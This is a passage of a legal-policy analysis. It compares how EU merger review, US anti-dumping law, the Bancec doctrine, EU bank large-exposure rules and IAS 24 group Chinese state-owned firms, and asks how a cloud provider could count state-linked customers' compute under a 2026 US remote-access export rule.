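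The method still needs a limit on which firms to count. In the Sinochem case, the Commission avoided deciding whether state firms belonged together, but it still had to decide whether to include private ones. Privately owned Chinese firms supplied another 40–50% of the world's raw penicillin, and including them would have raised the combined share above 70% and made approval much harder to justify. The Commission left them out after examining whether the Chinese state could influence them, stating only in a footnote that such influence "could be excluded".

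The widest grouping of state-owned companies is also not always the worst case in merger law, because it can place the buyer and the target in the same group. The deal may then count as an internal restructuring, which needs no approval.

The method fails when the narrow and wide counts lead to different results. This happened with CGN's turnover, so the Commission had to choose between the two counts.

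Merger review suits this approach because it concerns one deal at one point in time. The parties must wait for approval, so they have a strong reason to supply the data. The Commission can check it by sending questions to competitors and customers. Even so, in the KraussMaffei case ChemChina could supply information about other state firms only "to its best knowledge". It had pointed out that there were 32 provincial SASACs and many more below them.

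As a first check, a cloud provider could use the same arithmetic and add up the compute of every account it can link to the Chinese state. If the total were below the threshold, the provider would not need to decide which firms belong together. The exception for internal restructurings does not arise here, because adding a customer can only raise the total. For a small provider with a few state-owned clients, this check could be enough for months at a time.

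Large providers would soon have difficulty because they must keep updating their count. Suppose a provider's state-linked accounts use 80% of the threshold in total, and a shipping company then signs a contract worth another 25%. Together they would use 105%, so the provider must decide whether the shipping company belongs with the others before it knows which checks to apply. It may have to decide again the following week, when a different contract expires. The Commission used market shares for a fixed year, so no new sale could change its calculation partway through.

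The Commission's worst case also covered the whole world market for penicillin, while a provider can calculate one only for its own sales. A low total may simply mean that the state firms split their purchases among several providers.

When the quick answer fails, the Commission can investigate and issue a reasoned decision. A compute provider has no comparable power to demand documents, and it has an incentive to leave awkward questions open because it earns money from the customer. It also couldn't take a list of which enterprises belong together from the EU cases, because the Commission set no precedent whenever it approved a deal without deciding that question.

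### Did the Commission treat European and Chinese firms alike?

The decisions support part of Zhang's charge that the Commission held Chinese state firms to a stricter standard than European ones. In EDF's case, the test was already worded in terms of possibility, since the Commission required that the state be unable to impose or facilitate coordination. However, the evidence that satisfied the test differed between Chinese and European firms.

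Separate directors and confidentiality rules helped persuade the Commission that EDF was independent, but did little to persuade it that CGN was. The Commission found EDF independent even though the French state played a part in setting its strategy, yet SASAC's influence on CGN's strategy was a main reason it did not find CGN independent. It dismissed the Belgian worry about the APE because the agency's role was "clearly limited", but gave little weight to the limits that Chinese law places on SASAC.

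The European Commission also treated missing evidence unevenly. In assessing EDF's independence, it relied on the company's own information, noted that its investigation had found nothing to the contrary, and cited no statement from the French government about how that government used its shareholdings. For Sinochem, it said that it needed to hear from the Chinese state. It had some reason to ask for more there, because outside sources suggested that the state influenced commercial decisions.

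Some differences between the cases justify different results. The French state's representatives held at most a third of the seats on EDF's board, while SASAC appointed seven of CGN's nine directors. Most of GDF Suez belonged to other shareholders, who would have lost money if the company had competed less hard to help EDF. EDF and GDF Suez also had a record of competing, while CGN had joined its main domestic rival in a government-backed export alliance. Clifford Chance's *EU Merger Control and Chinese SOEs* (2011), written for clients, described the criteria as neither exhaustive nor cumulative, and included as one factor how far a state firm effectively competed with other public companies. EDF had a much better case than CGN on that factor.

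During the Pirelli review, a Commission spokesperson told the German broadcaster DW that CNRC's being a foreign company "plays no role". The spokesperson said state ownership mattered only for checking whether other state firms were active in Pirelli's markets. This fairly describes how the Commission assessed competition in the Pirelli case, but it does not answer the charge, which is about how much proof the Commission requires. The statement also came before the CGN ruling, in which state ownership also decided whether the Commission had jurisdiction.

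Separate treatment did not always favour French companies. In 2017 the Commission reviewed and approved EDF's purchase of New NP, Areva's reactor business, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The French state controlled both groups, with 84.5% of EDF and 87% of Areva according to Enerdata's *EDF and Areva will merge their nuclear reactor activities (France)*. The sale was part of a rescue in which the state also put new capital into Areva. EDF would not have needed the review if the two groups had counted as one unit, so the case is poor evidence of favouritism. It is still striking that the two could count as separate while their common owner was reorganising their industry, given how heavily SASAC's power to guide investment counted against CGN.

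The Commission also asked different questions in the two cases. It asked whether EDF was independent of one rival, but it asked whether CGN was independent of its owner and then extended the answer to a whole industry. If it had asked only whether CGN was independent of ChemChina, it might well have found that it was.

Comparing particular firms is also closer to what a compute provider needs to find out, which is whether two specific customers are working together. A provider would need to compare only the few central enterprises whose combined use could come near the threshold. The 101 enterprises form 5,050 possible pairs, but most of the enterprises are probably small users.

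## US anti-dumping law: state control presumed until disproved

When the European Commission lacked evidence about a Chinese state firm's independence, as with Sinochem, it could leave the question open and approve the deal. In anti-dumping cases, the US Commerce Department instead presumes that the Chinese state controls every exporter in China, including private ones, and puts them all in one group with one duty rate. An exporter that wants its own rate must prove that the state does not control its exports.

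Dumping is the sale of goods abroad for less than fair value, and an anti-dumping duty makes up the difference. Commerce can usually base fair value on a producer's prices at home. It does not trust those prices in a "nonmarket economy", its label for a country where costs and prices do not follow market principles. Instead, it values the inputs used to make the product at prices from a market economy. In a case about diamond sawblades, for example, it valued a Chinese producer's steel plate using Indian trade data. If the resulting value is above the US price, the difference is the dumping margin, which sets the duty rate.

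Under the current rule, 19 CFR 351.108 (eCFR, *Rates for entities exporting merchandise from nonmarket economies in antidumping proceedings*), the Commerce Department may treat all firms in a nonmarket economy as parts of a single "government-controlled entity" and apply one rate to everything that entity exports. Commerce had followed this practice for more than thirty years before codifying it. It proposed to codify and update its method in July 2024, in *Regulations Enhancing the Administration of the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Trade Remedy*, and the final version took effect on 15 January 2025.

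### What an exporter has to show

Commerce looks first at ownership. If the government owns more than half of an exporter, directly or through other companies, Commerce will not give the exporter a separate rate, even if it sets its own prices and picks its own managers. National, provincial and local stakes all count. For majority state-owned firms the presumption has therefore become a fixed rule, which they can avoid only by showing that the state does not own a majority.

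A government stake of 50% or less also rules out a separate rate if it gives the government significant influence out of proportion to the stake's size, or if the government can veto the firm's production, commercial and export decisions. The same applies if officials, government representatives or their relatives hold posts from which they can influence those decisions, or if the law or the firm's own articles oblige it to keep officials or government representatives in such posts.

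An exporter that passes the ownership test must then show that the government does not control its export activities, either in law or in fact. The Federal Circuit (2023), the appeals court for trade cases, confirmed that a firm must show both. To show the absence of legal control, an exporter can point to laws that decentralise control of companies, licences free of state conditions, and the absence of any duty to put officials in management. Much of this evidence is the same for every company in the country, so it does little to distinguish one from another. In its 2013 *Final Results of Redetermination Pursuant to Remand Order*, the Commerce Department described the legal factors as showing that an exporter is able to make its own commercial decisions, which leaves open whether it does.

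The factual part has four long-standing tests:

- **Export prices.** Commerce checks whether a government agency sets them or has to approve them. In the sawblades case, the exporter submitted emails in which its general manager negotiated prices with American customers.
- **Contracts.** The firm must be able to negotiate and sign them without government involvement. The same exporter supplied documents on its purchases of raw materials.
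- **Choice of management.** The firm must be able to select its managers independently of the government.
- **Proceeds.** The firm must keep the money from its export sales and decide for itself what to do with profits and how to finance losses.

The 2024 regulation adds tests for whether officials or their relatives hold posts that influence exports, and for any other evidence of direct or indirect government influence. All of these tests concern exporting, so a firm without a majority state owner could take direction from the state in other parts of its business and still pass.

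Commerce generally skips the analysis if the exporter's sole owner is a foreign company registered and headquartered in a market economy. However, it may place a company located in a third country in the China-wide entity if the Chinese state owns or controls even part of it. Commerce makes that decision case by case. According to International Trade Today's *Commerce Issues Final Rule Amending AD/CVD Procedures, Updates NME Policy* (2024), this lets it consider the state's legal and administrative means of control in that country.

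### Sigma and the reason for the burden

The leading case arose from an anti-dumping order that Commerce imposed on Chinese iron castings in 1986. When it reviewed the years 1987 to 1989, Commerce first gave the manufacturers separate margins, then replaced them with one country-wide rate. That rate was 24.21% for the earlier year and 45.92% for the later one, according to the Court of International Trade (1996), which hears challenges to Commerce's decisions. Commerce calculated the rate as an average, and assigned firms that had not replied the highest margin it had found for any branch of the national metals trading corporation that had replied.

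American importers argued that one exporter, Guangdong Metals & Minerals, was independent of that corporation. The court told Commerce to give Guangdong a chance to prove it. Guangdong submitted copies of Chinese laws and a certificate from the national corporation stating that it did not exercise control. Commerce found that Guangdong had not shown independence in law for the earlier year, and had shown it in law but not in fact for the later year. The certificate did not prove independence, since a corporation that did control Guangdong could have signed the same one.

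The Federal Circuit approved the presumption when the case reached it on appeal as *Sigma Corp. v. U.S.* (1997). It gave two reasons, which it repeated in *Jilin Forest Industry Jinqiao Flooring Group Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2025). The first was that Congress had itself linked nonmarket economies with government control of prices and output. The second was that exporters "have the best access to information" about whether the state controls them.

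Jilin, a wood flooring maker, had held a separate rate of 3.31%. In a later review, Commerce found that Jilin had not disproved state control and moved it to the China-wide rate of 25.62%, although Jilin had cooperated fully. The trade court agreed that Jilin had failed to disprove control but thought the policy unlawful, so Commerce, under protest, calculated an individual rate of zero. The Federal Circuit reversed and restored the 25.62% rate. It reasoned that a presumption is valid if the fact proved has a rational connection to the fact inferred, and it found that connection in the statute, because government ownership of the means of production is among the factors that make a country a nonmarket economy.

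This argument is good for the average firm in such an economy but weaker for any particular flooring company, because a country can qualify when its steel, energy and banking are under state control even if many of its exporters are private. The argument about access to information applies to every firm, whatever the rest of the economy looks like, because each firm knows its own affairs better than Commerce does.

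### Diamond sawblades and the chain up to SASAC

The sawblades litigation tested how far state control passes down a chain of shareholdings. SASAC owned all of the Central Iron and Steel Research Institute (CISRI). CISRI owned most of Advanced Technology & Materials (AT&M) at the start of Commerce's investigation period and slightly under half by the end. AT&M was a holding company with two sawblade producers under it. Commerce had already combined AT&M and the two producers into one exporter because of their ordinary corporate ties, a step it calls "collapsing". The parties disputed whether the combined exporter also belonged to the China-wide entity.

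In 2006 Commerce decided that the state did not control AT&M and gave the company its own rate of 2.50%. American sawblade makers had pointed out that SASAC could hire and fire CISRI's managers. Commerce replied that they had offered no evidence that SASAC could control AT&M in this way. This reply put the burden of proof on the wrong party, because the presumption of state control required AT&M to show that the state did not control it.

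The Court of International Trade sent the decision back twice. In *Advanced Technology & Materials Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2012), Judge Kenton Musgrave rejected Commerce's view of SASAC as a passive investor. Commerce had relied on CISRI's legal form, on company laws that separate owners from managers, and on CISRI having only a minority of AT&M's board, with four representatives. Musgrave found that those laws let a controlling shareholder choose the board, which then chooses the managers. The other shareholders could block a candidate but lacked CISRI's power to decide who the candidates were. He also considered the test unclear. "Governmental control" seemed to him "a fuzzy concept", since some degree of it runs from the main shareholder through the board and the general manager to daily export decisions.

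Commerce reversed its decision in May 2013, under protest, and this time counted CISRI's shares as the government's. The four CISRI officials on the board had actively helped choose AT&M's managers. CISRI had also nominated the other five directors, including AT&M's president, who also chaired the main sawblade producer. Commerce concluded that AT&M had not chosen its management independently of the state, and failing that one test was enough to keep the presumption of state control in place. The trade court upheld the decision in October 2013, and the Federal Circuit affirmed it a year later.

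AT&M had objected that Commerce showed no link between these appointments and the price of a sawblade. Commerce answered that choice of management was itself one of the tests. That reading of the test is correct, but it doesn't rebut AT&M's factual point. Commerce had shown that a state-owned shareholder picked the managers, and inferred from this that the firm's exports were not independent.

Commerce also wrote in 2013 that the central question was whether the state exercised its control, and that the potential for control was not enough. Under the current, stricter regulation, Commerce can treat a state stake as a sign of control if it gives the government the potential to control the firm's general operations, and a majority stake is conclusive. CISRI's stake of just under half would not trigger the majority rule, but AT&M would probably still fail to disprove state control because of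 the officials on its board.

The parties fought for so long because the duty rates were so far apart. On sawblades worth $1 million, the duty would be $25,000 at AT&M's original rate and about $1.64 million at the China-wide rate of 164.09%. In the first yearly review, Commerce calculated a margin of only 0.15% from AT&M's own data. After AT&M lost its separate status, Commerce averaged that margin with the China-wide rate and applied the result, 82.12%, to the whole entity. The Federal Circuit upheld the 82.12% rate even though AT&M had cooperated throughout the review, according to Justia's *Diamond Sawblades Manufacturers Coalition v. United States* (2017).

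After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against zeroing, a calculation method in which sales above fair value do not offset sales below it, Commerce recalculated AT&M's original margin as zero and lifted the order for AT&M in March 2013. According to the Commerce Department's *Final Results of Redetermination*, it later decided to reinstate the order because AT&M now belonged to the China-wide entity, whose rate had never depended on zeroing. AT&M was part of that entity because it had not disproved state control, so it was again subject to duties despite its own margin of zero.

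Companies with well-known non-Chinese names can also be treated as state-controlled. In a tyre case published by FindLaw, the trade court upheld Commerce's finding that Pirelli, which a ChemChina subsidiary bought in 2015, had not disproved Chinese government control in fact.

### How often firms succeed

In the original wood-flooring investigation, which ended in 2011, all 74 exporters that applied on time received separate rates, as the Federal Circuit recorded in Jilin's appeal. This result comes from one industry under the older rules, so it is weak evidence of the success rate across all cases. The 74 probably also had good prospects, because exporters that expected to fail had less reason to apply. However, Commerce wrote in 2013 that numerous Chinese firms had shown that they controlled their own exports.

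The presumption makes more sense as a way to get firms to submit evidence than as a prediction about individual firms, because it was wrong about every flooring exporter that contested it on time.

Exporters can lose a separate rate, as Jilin, AT&M and the tyre maker Double Coin all did after winning one in the original investigation. The Federal Circuit decided Double Coin's case in 2021. An exporter with a separate rate has to certify in every yearly review that it still qualifies. Under the current regulation, exporters with a majority state owner, including any that SASAC wholly owns, should all fail to qualify.

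### The WTO's "public body" ruling

In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled against Commerce on the meaning of state ownership in the subsidy part of a dispute with China known as DS379. Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, a subsidy generally must come from a government or a "public body". Commerce had imposed duties to offset subsidies on Chinese goods such as steel pipe and tyres, partly because their makers had bought inputs cheaply from state-owned suppliers. It treated these suppliers as public bodies mainly because the government owned most of their shares.

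The Appellate Body held that a firm is a public body only if it possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority. Majority government ownership is not enough to establish this, and the investigating authority must examine the evidence. The Appellate Body still upheld Commerce's finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, because Commerce had gathered evidence that they carried out government policy through their lending.

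This does not contradict the sawblades decisions, because subsidy law and anti-dumping law treat a firm's tie to the state differently. In a subsidy case, Commerce decides whether a firm's sale or loan counts as an act of government, as a ministry's grant would. In an anti-dumping case, it decides whether the government controls the firm's exports. A steelmaker that followed the state's orders on everything it sold, but had no authority over anyone else, would fail the separate-rate test and still not be a public body.

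In 2016 a WTO panel in another dispute between China and the United States, DS471, found that presuming a single rate for all exporters in a nonmarket economy violated the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The agreement generally requires a separate margin for each known exporter. Commerce kept the presumption and wrote it into its regulations in 2024.

### Whether the burden is in the right place

Commerce sees an exporter's board minutes, contracts and emails only if the exporter hands them over. If Commerce had to prove control, a state-controlled firm could win by withholding them. In the sawblades case, much of the evidence on how AT&M chose its managers came from the exporter's replies to Commerce's questions. The American sawblade makers could quote the law on SASAC's powers, but they could not have produced that evidence.

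The exporter's knowledge has limits, though. The company can show who signed a contract, but it can hardly show that nobody in government influenced the signer. Guizhou Tyre, another Chinese exporter, told the Federal Circuit in 2024 that Commerce was making firms "completely disprove potential government control", according to Trade Law Daily's *Tire Exporter Says Commerce Misapplies Presumption of Foreign State Control* (2024). Guizhou Tyre relied on the "bursting bubble" theory, under which a presumption only obliges the other party to produce evidence. Once that party has done so, the decision-maker weighs the evidence without the presumption.

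When the evidence is mixed, Commerce's approach counts the remaining doubt against the firm, while Guizhou's would stop doing so once the firm had given a credible answer. Guizhou's approach would still require the firm to produce its documents, which is the main benefit of the presumption. But a controlled firm could more easily rebut the presumption with a well-prepared file, because Commerce has few other sources to check it against.

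Applying for a separate rate takes time and money. The Commerce Department's *Separate-Rates Practice and Application of Combination Rates in Antidumping Investigations* (2005) introduced a formal application process. An exporter now normally has 21 days from the official notice to apply in a new investigation, and 14 days in a yearly review. If it misses the deadline, Commerce may assign it the country-wide rate. An applicant that Commerce selects for individual examination must also answer full questionnaires or lose its eligibility. A large exporter facing a rate of 164% will pay lawyers to do this, but a small one might find it cheaper to stop selling to the United States. The courts offer some protection against unfair procedure. In 2002 the Court of International Trade held that Commerce could not lawfully apply the country-wide rate to Yancheng Foreign Trade, because it had not given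 the company an adequate chance to disprove state control.

The presumption is much less useful for identifying firms that act together. AT&M was in the China-wide entity because CISRI had chosen its managers, while thirteen other companies were in it because they had not answered a questionnaire. Commerce had not established that those thirteen took instructions from the same people as AT&M, or from anyone. AT&M argued that it was the only sawblade exporter shown to be state-controlled, so its margin of zero should be the entity's rate. Commerce refused, citing the thirteen companies that had not responded.

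Such a loose group is workable in anti-dumping law because the duty is a percentage, which does not rise merely because another exporter joins. A compute threshold, however, applies to the group's total compute. If a provider presumed that all state firms were one customer, every firm that failed to reply would add to that total and bring the others closer to the limit.

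## Laws that keep state-owned firms separate

US anti-dumping law treats every exporter in a nonmarket economy as part of the state until the exporter proves otherwise. Other rules treat state-owned firms as separate by default, or group them but relax the consequences. Examples include a clause in China's Company Law, a US Supreme Court ruling about a Cuban bank, the EU limit on a bank's lending to connected borrowers, and an international accounting standard. These rules have different purposes, and only some of the reasons behind them apply to computing power.

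### The exception in China's Company Law

Under Article 265 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which took effect on 1 July 2024, state-controlled enterprises do not have a "related-party relationship" with each other "solely due to being controlled by the state". The article otherwise defines the term broadly, to include the link between a company's controlling shareholder, director or senior officer and any enterprise they control, as well as any other link that could lead to a transfer of the company's interests. Without the exception, State Grid and the national salt corporation would probably be related parties, because the state controls both.

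The law uses this definition in its rules against self-dealing, such as a director buying supplies at a high price from a relative's firm. Mondaq's *Analysis of Changes to Related Party Transaction Rules for Non-Listed Companies* explains that the revised law extends these rules to supervisors, to close relatives of directors and executives, and to the firms such people control. Article 265 does not explain the state exception, but a likely reason is that state firms trade with each other constantly. If common state control made them related, routine purchases such as a railway's electricity would be treated as possible self-dealing.

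The exception covers firms linked "solely" by state control, so two subsidiaries of State Grid would presumably still be related, because they also share a parent company. The exception means only that common state control does not by itself bring two firms under the self-dealing rules. It presupposes that the state controls both firms, so it is not evidence that they act independently of each other.

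### Bancec: a state's company is presumed separate

In 1960 Cuba set up a state-owned foreign-trade bank, Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba (Bancec). That September, Bancec tried to collect $193,280.30 from the American bank now called Citibank, on a letter of credit for a shipment of sugar. Within days, Cuba seized all of Citibank's Cuban branches. Citibank kept the money to cover part of its loss, and Bancec sued for it in New York. In *First National City Bank v. Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether Citibank could offset what it owed Bancec against what the Cuban state owed Citibank.

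The Court held that if a government sets up a company as a separate legal entity, courts should normally treat it as one. Its main concern was that lenders might hesitate to deal with Cuban state companies without a government guarantee if anyone with a claim against Cuba could collect from any of them. The Court also wanted to respect other countries' choices about how to organise their economies, and it quoted a more self-interested reason from a congressional report. If American courts ignored the divisions between a foreign state's companies, foreign courts might ignore those between American ones.

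Courts presume that a state-owned company is legally separate from the state. They may disregard that separation if the state controls the company so extensively that the company is merely its agent, or if respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice.

The Court relied on the injustice exception in Bancec's case. Cuba had dissolved Bancec about three weeks after the lawsuit began, so any money recovered would have gone to the Cuban government or its central bank. Neither could have sued in its own name without facing Citibank's counterclaim. The Court did not rely on the control exception, although Bancec looked like a strong candidate for it. The Cuban government had supplied all its capital, owned all its stock and took its profits. Delegates from government ministries ran it, and its president, Che Guevara, also headed the central bank.

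Bancec's lawyers replied that the claim had since passed to a new state trading company. The Court rejected this argument because accepting it would let governments escape international law "simply by creating juridical entities whenever the need arises". It allowed Citibank to set off its losses. All nine justices accepted the presumption and its exceptions, but three would have sent the case back to the lower court because the evidence was thin. Only one witness had testified about Bancec's legal status and autonomy.

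The Court gave "no mechanical formula" for deciding when an exception applies, but lower courts have since developed five factors, which the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* lists. Judges consider how much economic control the government has, whether it receives the profits, and how far its officials direct the company. They also consider whether the government is the real beneficiary of the company's conduct, and whether separation would let the state use American courts while avoiding its obligations. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, met the test when it tried to enforce a $1.2 billion arbitration award against Venezuela, and a federal appeals court agreed to disregard the separate status of the national oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela. Congress has removed the presumption of separateness for some judgments against state sponsors of terrorism.

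Bancec had also argued that Cuban law should decide whether it was separate from the state. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a company's home law normally governs its internal affairs, but would not extend that law to the rights of outsiders, because a state could then use its own legislation to protect itself from their claims. The same objection applies to relying on Article 265 in a compute rule. The Chinese legislature can decide which deals a Chinese company must treat as self-dealing, but a foreign regulator has no reason to let it decide which companies count as one customer under the regulator's own rule.

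American law therefore treats the same kind of firm in opposite ways. In a lawsuit over the Chinese state's debts, courts presume that a Chinese exporter with a majority state owner is separate from the state. In an anti-dumping case, the Commerce Department treats that exporter as state-controlled, and the exporter cannot rebut the finding. The two rules can coexist because a court is deciding who must pay a debt, while the Commerce Department is deciding whose prices it can trust.

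### The EU limit on a bank's exposure to one state

Under Article 395 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank's exposure to one client or group of connected clients generally may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital. Exposure is what the bank could lose if the client fails to pay. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb losses while the bank stays in business. The limit makes a bank likely to survive the failure of its largest borrower. Like a compute threshold, the limit applies to a group's total.

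Article 4(1)(39) of the regulation, quoted in a circular from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, gives two grounds for treating clients as connected. If one client controls another, the bank must treat them as a single risk "unless it is shown otherwise". Clients without a control relationship are still connected if repayment difficulties at one would probably cause difficulties at the others.

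The European Banking Authority (EBA), which issues guidance on EU banking rules, explains the reasoning in its *Guidelines on connected clients under Article 4(1)(39) of Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). A parent company in financial trouble can use its legal rights to take money out of a subsidiary, which may then fail as well, in what the EBA calls a "domino effect".

By default, the same rule applies to governments, so the state and every firm it controls form one group. But the regulation also lets a bank form a separate group around each firm that the central government directly controls, which the EBA calls the "alternative approach". The bank may do this for only some of those firms, and the government belongs to every group. British banks have the same option under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance, *Identification of groups of connected clients for large exposures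 purposes*.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of Tier 1 capital, so its limit is €2.5 billion. It holds €0.4 billion of a state's bonds and has lent €1.5 billion to the state's power company, €1.1 billion to its railway and €0.9 billion to its telecom company. The state directly controls all three firms.

| Group | Exposure | Share of Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|
| State and all three firms (default) | €3.9 billion | 39% |
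| State and power company | €1.9 billion | 19% |
| State and railway | €1.5 billion | 15% |
| State and telecom company | €1.3 billion | 13% |
| Power company and railway, if one depends on the other | €2.6 billion | 26% |

Under the default rule, the bank is far over the limit. If it forms a separate group around each firm, every group is below the limit, even though the state's bonds count in all three. The bank could also comply by separating only the power company, because the state, the railway and the telecom company together come to 24%. According to the EBA, government debt that carries a zero risk weight is exempt from the limit. If these bonds qualify, the default total falls to 35%, which is still over the limit.

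The bank may disregard the firms' common owner, but not a direct financial link between them. For example, if the railway buys so much electricity that the power company could not repay its loans without that income, the bank must form an additional group of these two firms, without the state. Their combined exposure is €100 million over the limit, as the last row of the table shows.

The option covers only firms that the government controls directly, and each firm's subsidiaries stay in its group. If a state owns its firms through a single holding company, they all fall into one group, although a bank can separate identical firms that another state owns directly. To apply the rule to China's central enterprises, a bank would have to decide whether SASAC is part of the central government. If it is, each enterprise could have its own group, but if SASAC is a separate legal entity under the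 government, they would all belong to one.

The EBA expects banks to identify all control relationships but to match their search for economic dependence to the size of the exposure. They should search more thoroughly once their exposure to a single client passes 5% of Tier 1 capital. The EBA also accepts that two banks may reach different conclusions about the same firms, because the judgement depends on what each bank knows.

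The EBA does not treat clients as connected just because they are in the same industry. It distinguishes a shock that hits a whole sector from trouble that spreads from one firm to another, and leaves sector risk to other rules. The European Commission, by contrast, grouped Chinese state firms by industry in its CGN decision.

### IAS 24: related, but excused from the detail

Companies that follow international accounting standards must disclose their dealings with related parties, because a company may sell to its parent at a price it would offer nobody else. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures* treats firms controlled by the same government as related parties, but excuses them from disclosing the usual details of their transactions, such as amounts, terms, guarantees and bad debts. They must still name the government, explain its relationship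 to them, report the nature and amount of each individually significant transaction, and indicate the extent of smaller ones that are significant together.

In 2003, the board that writes the standards removed an exemption for state-controlled firms because it thought full disclosure would not be a burden. It then heard that compliance was difficult in countries where government control is pervasive, and adopted the present compromise in 2009.

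The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2022) gives the board's reasons. A firm may not know that a supplier belongs to the same government, especially in a country with many state firms, so its disclosures would be incomplete. The benefit of disclosure did not always justify the cost, and long lists of ordinary transactions could hide the few that the relationship had affected. Some governments also set up firms to compete with each other, and these firms probably trade with each other as unrelated firms would.

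The board kept the duty to report significant transactions because such transactions are few and managers look at them closely. It expected managers to know the other party to a large deal, or to make the effort to find out.

The board also gave firms that a state owns through a holding company the same relief as firms that a state owns directly. Otherwise, firms in two countries with very similar arrangements would have disclosed very different amounts of information. Firms would also have had to decide whether a body between them and the state was part of the government, which is the difficulty that SASAC would create under the bank rule.

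One board member, Robert Garnett, voted against the revised standard. He agreed with the reasons for the relief but saw no grounds for limiting it to government-related firms. His objection is fair, because a large private group can also have many routine internal transactions. But a private group usually has a head office that knows which companies belong to it, so identifying related firms is mostly a problem for states.

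In the same revision, the board amended IFRS 8, the standard on how companies report the parts of their business. The board recognised that treating all government-related entities as "a single customer" might not be "practicable or meaningful", particularly where government control is pervasive. The question about compute customers is very similar, but the board was judging what would be useful in accounts, and a grouping of little use to investors may still matter to a regulator.

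### Which reasons carry over to compute

None of these rules measures what several firms could do by pooling their resources. The bank rule measures the risk that firms will default together, which can differ greatly from whether they share chips. A bank could rightly treat two state firms with sound, separate finances as unconnected, even if they train a model on the same cluster. It would group a small supplier with State Grid if the supplier would go bankrupt without State Grid's orders, though the supplier may never use State Grid's servers. A cloud provider that copied the bank's groups would miss the joint training project and wrongly count the supplier with State Grid.

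For compute providers, the bank rule's procedure is more useful than its test. A bank can start by treating each state firm as a separate group, then combine two firms if it finds a specific link between them. A compute provider could do the same, but look for shared use of compute instead of a risk that the firms would default together. For example, it could check whether one firm runs jobs on servers that another pays for.

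The extra scrutiny for larger exposures could also apply to compute. The EBA's 5% trigger is a fifth of the 25% limit. A provider that used the same ratio would start looking for links when a state firm reached 20% of the compute threshold. It would investigate four firms that each used 45% of the threshold, but not a hundred that each used 1%. It would miss firms just below the trigger, so six firms at 19% each could together exceed the threshold without being investigated.

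A bank also has a financial reason to look for links between borrowers, because if it misses one, it may lose money on both loans. A compute provider loses nothing if it misses a joint training run, so letting providers choose how to group their customers is riskier than letting banks do so, although banks also benefit from that choice because it lets them lend more.

The Supreme Court's concern for lenders hardly applies if crossing a compute threshold only means more checks, because adding two firms' compute together takes nothing from either firm. It applies more if crossing the threshold means being refused service, because a firm's customers and lenders would then have to worry about how much compute other state firms had bought.

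The injustice exception is easier to apply to compute. A compute rule could presume that state firms are separate, but disregard the separation if the state created a company or moved a contract to stay below the limit. Timing would be a problem, because a provider would need to recognise the manoeuvre before the training run ended. The Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled 22 years after Bancec sued and could consult the Cuban laws that dissolved the bank.

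The control exception is less helpful because it concerns a firm's relationship with the state. Venezuela's control of its oil company was a reason to hold the company liable for the state's debts, but it would not show that the company shared computers with a state-owned electricity supplier.

The accounting board's practical reasons apply most directly to cloud providers. A provider knows even less than a state firm does about which other firms belong to the same government, and it too can focus on a few large contracts. But a missed link usually does less harm in accounting than it would here, because a reader who overlooks a related-party sale only gets a less accurate picture of one company.

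The board's point about competition also applies in part, because state firms that compete with each other have less reason to share chips. Real rivalry is therefore some evidence for counting them separately. But the state can curb it, as it set out to do through an export alliance between CGN and its main domestic competitor.

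## US export and cloud rules: headquarters, ownership and customer identity

The bank-lending and accounting rules group state-owned firms to measure credit risk or inform investors. The US export rule of November 2026 measures computing power, and a company may need a licence if the total is too high. The rule covers every Chinese state-owned firm, but it is unclear whether a provider must add their compute together.

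### How the November 2026 rule works

For years, the US government did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

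The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that Chinese companies have needed a licence since November 2023 to buy advanced chips, even through subsidiaries abroad. But they could apparently still rent the same chips from someone else's data center in Malaysia or Singapore. To stop this, BIS issued an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 while BIS was still collecting comments.

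The rule's main provision on data centers, 15 CFR 744.24, controls the movement and use of chips and affects rental contracts only indirectly. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they are going to a data center that gives certain customers more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

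If a data center lawfully buys chips and later rents too many of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its own licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this applies even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator.

Read literally, the licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to a data center above the limit, including chips meant for the operator's other customers. A mistake in counting Chinese customers could therefore delay a server meant for a German carmaker. BIS reviews applications case by case, so an operator that crosses the limit may still get a licence.

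Data centers that already supplied a "significant volume" of compute to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

How much the limit matters depends on where the chips are. Section 744.24 does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not left the country. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips whatever the volume, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company in Malaysia is exempt from this licence requirement, but it still has to count what it rents to Chinese customers.

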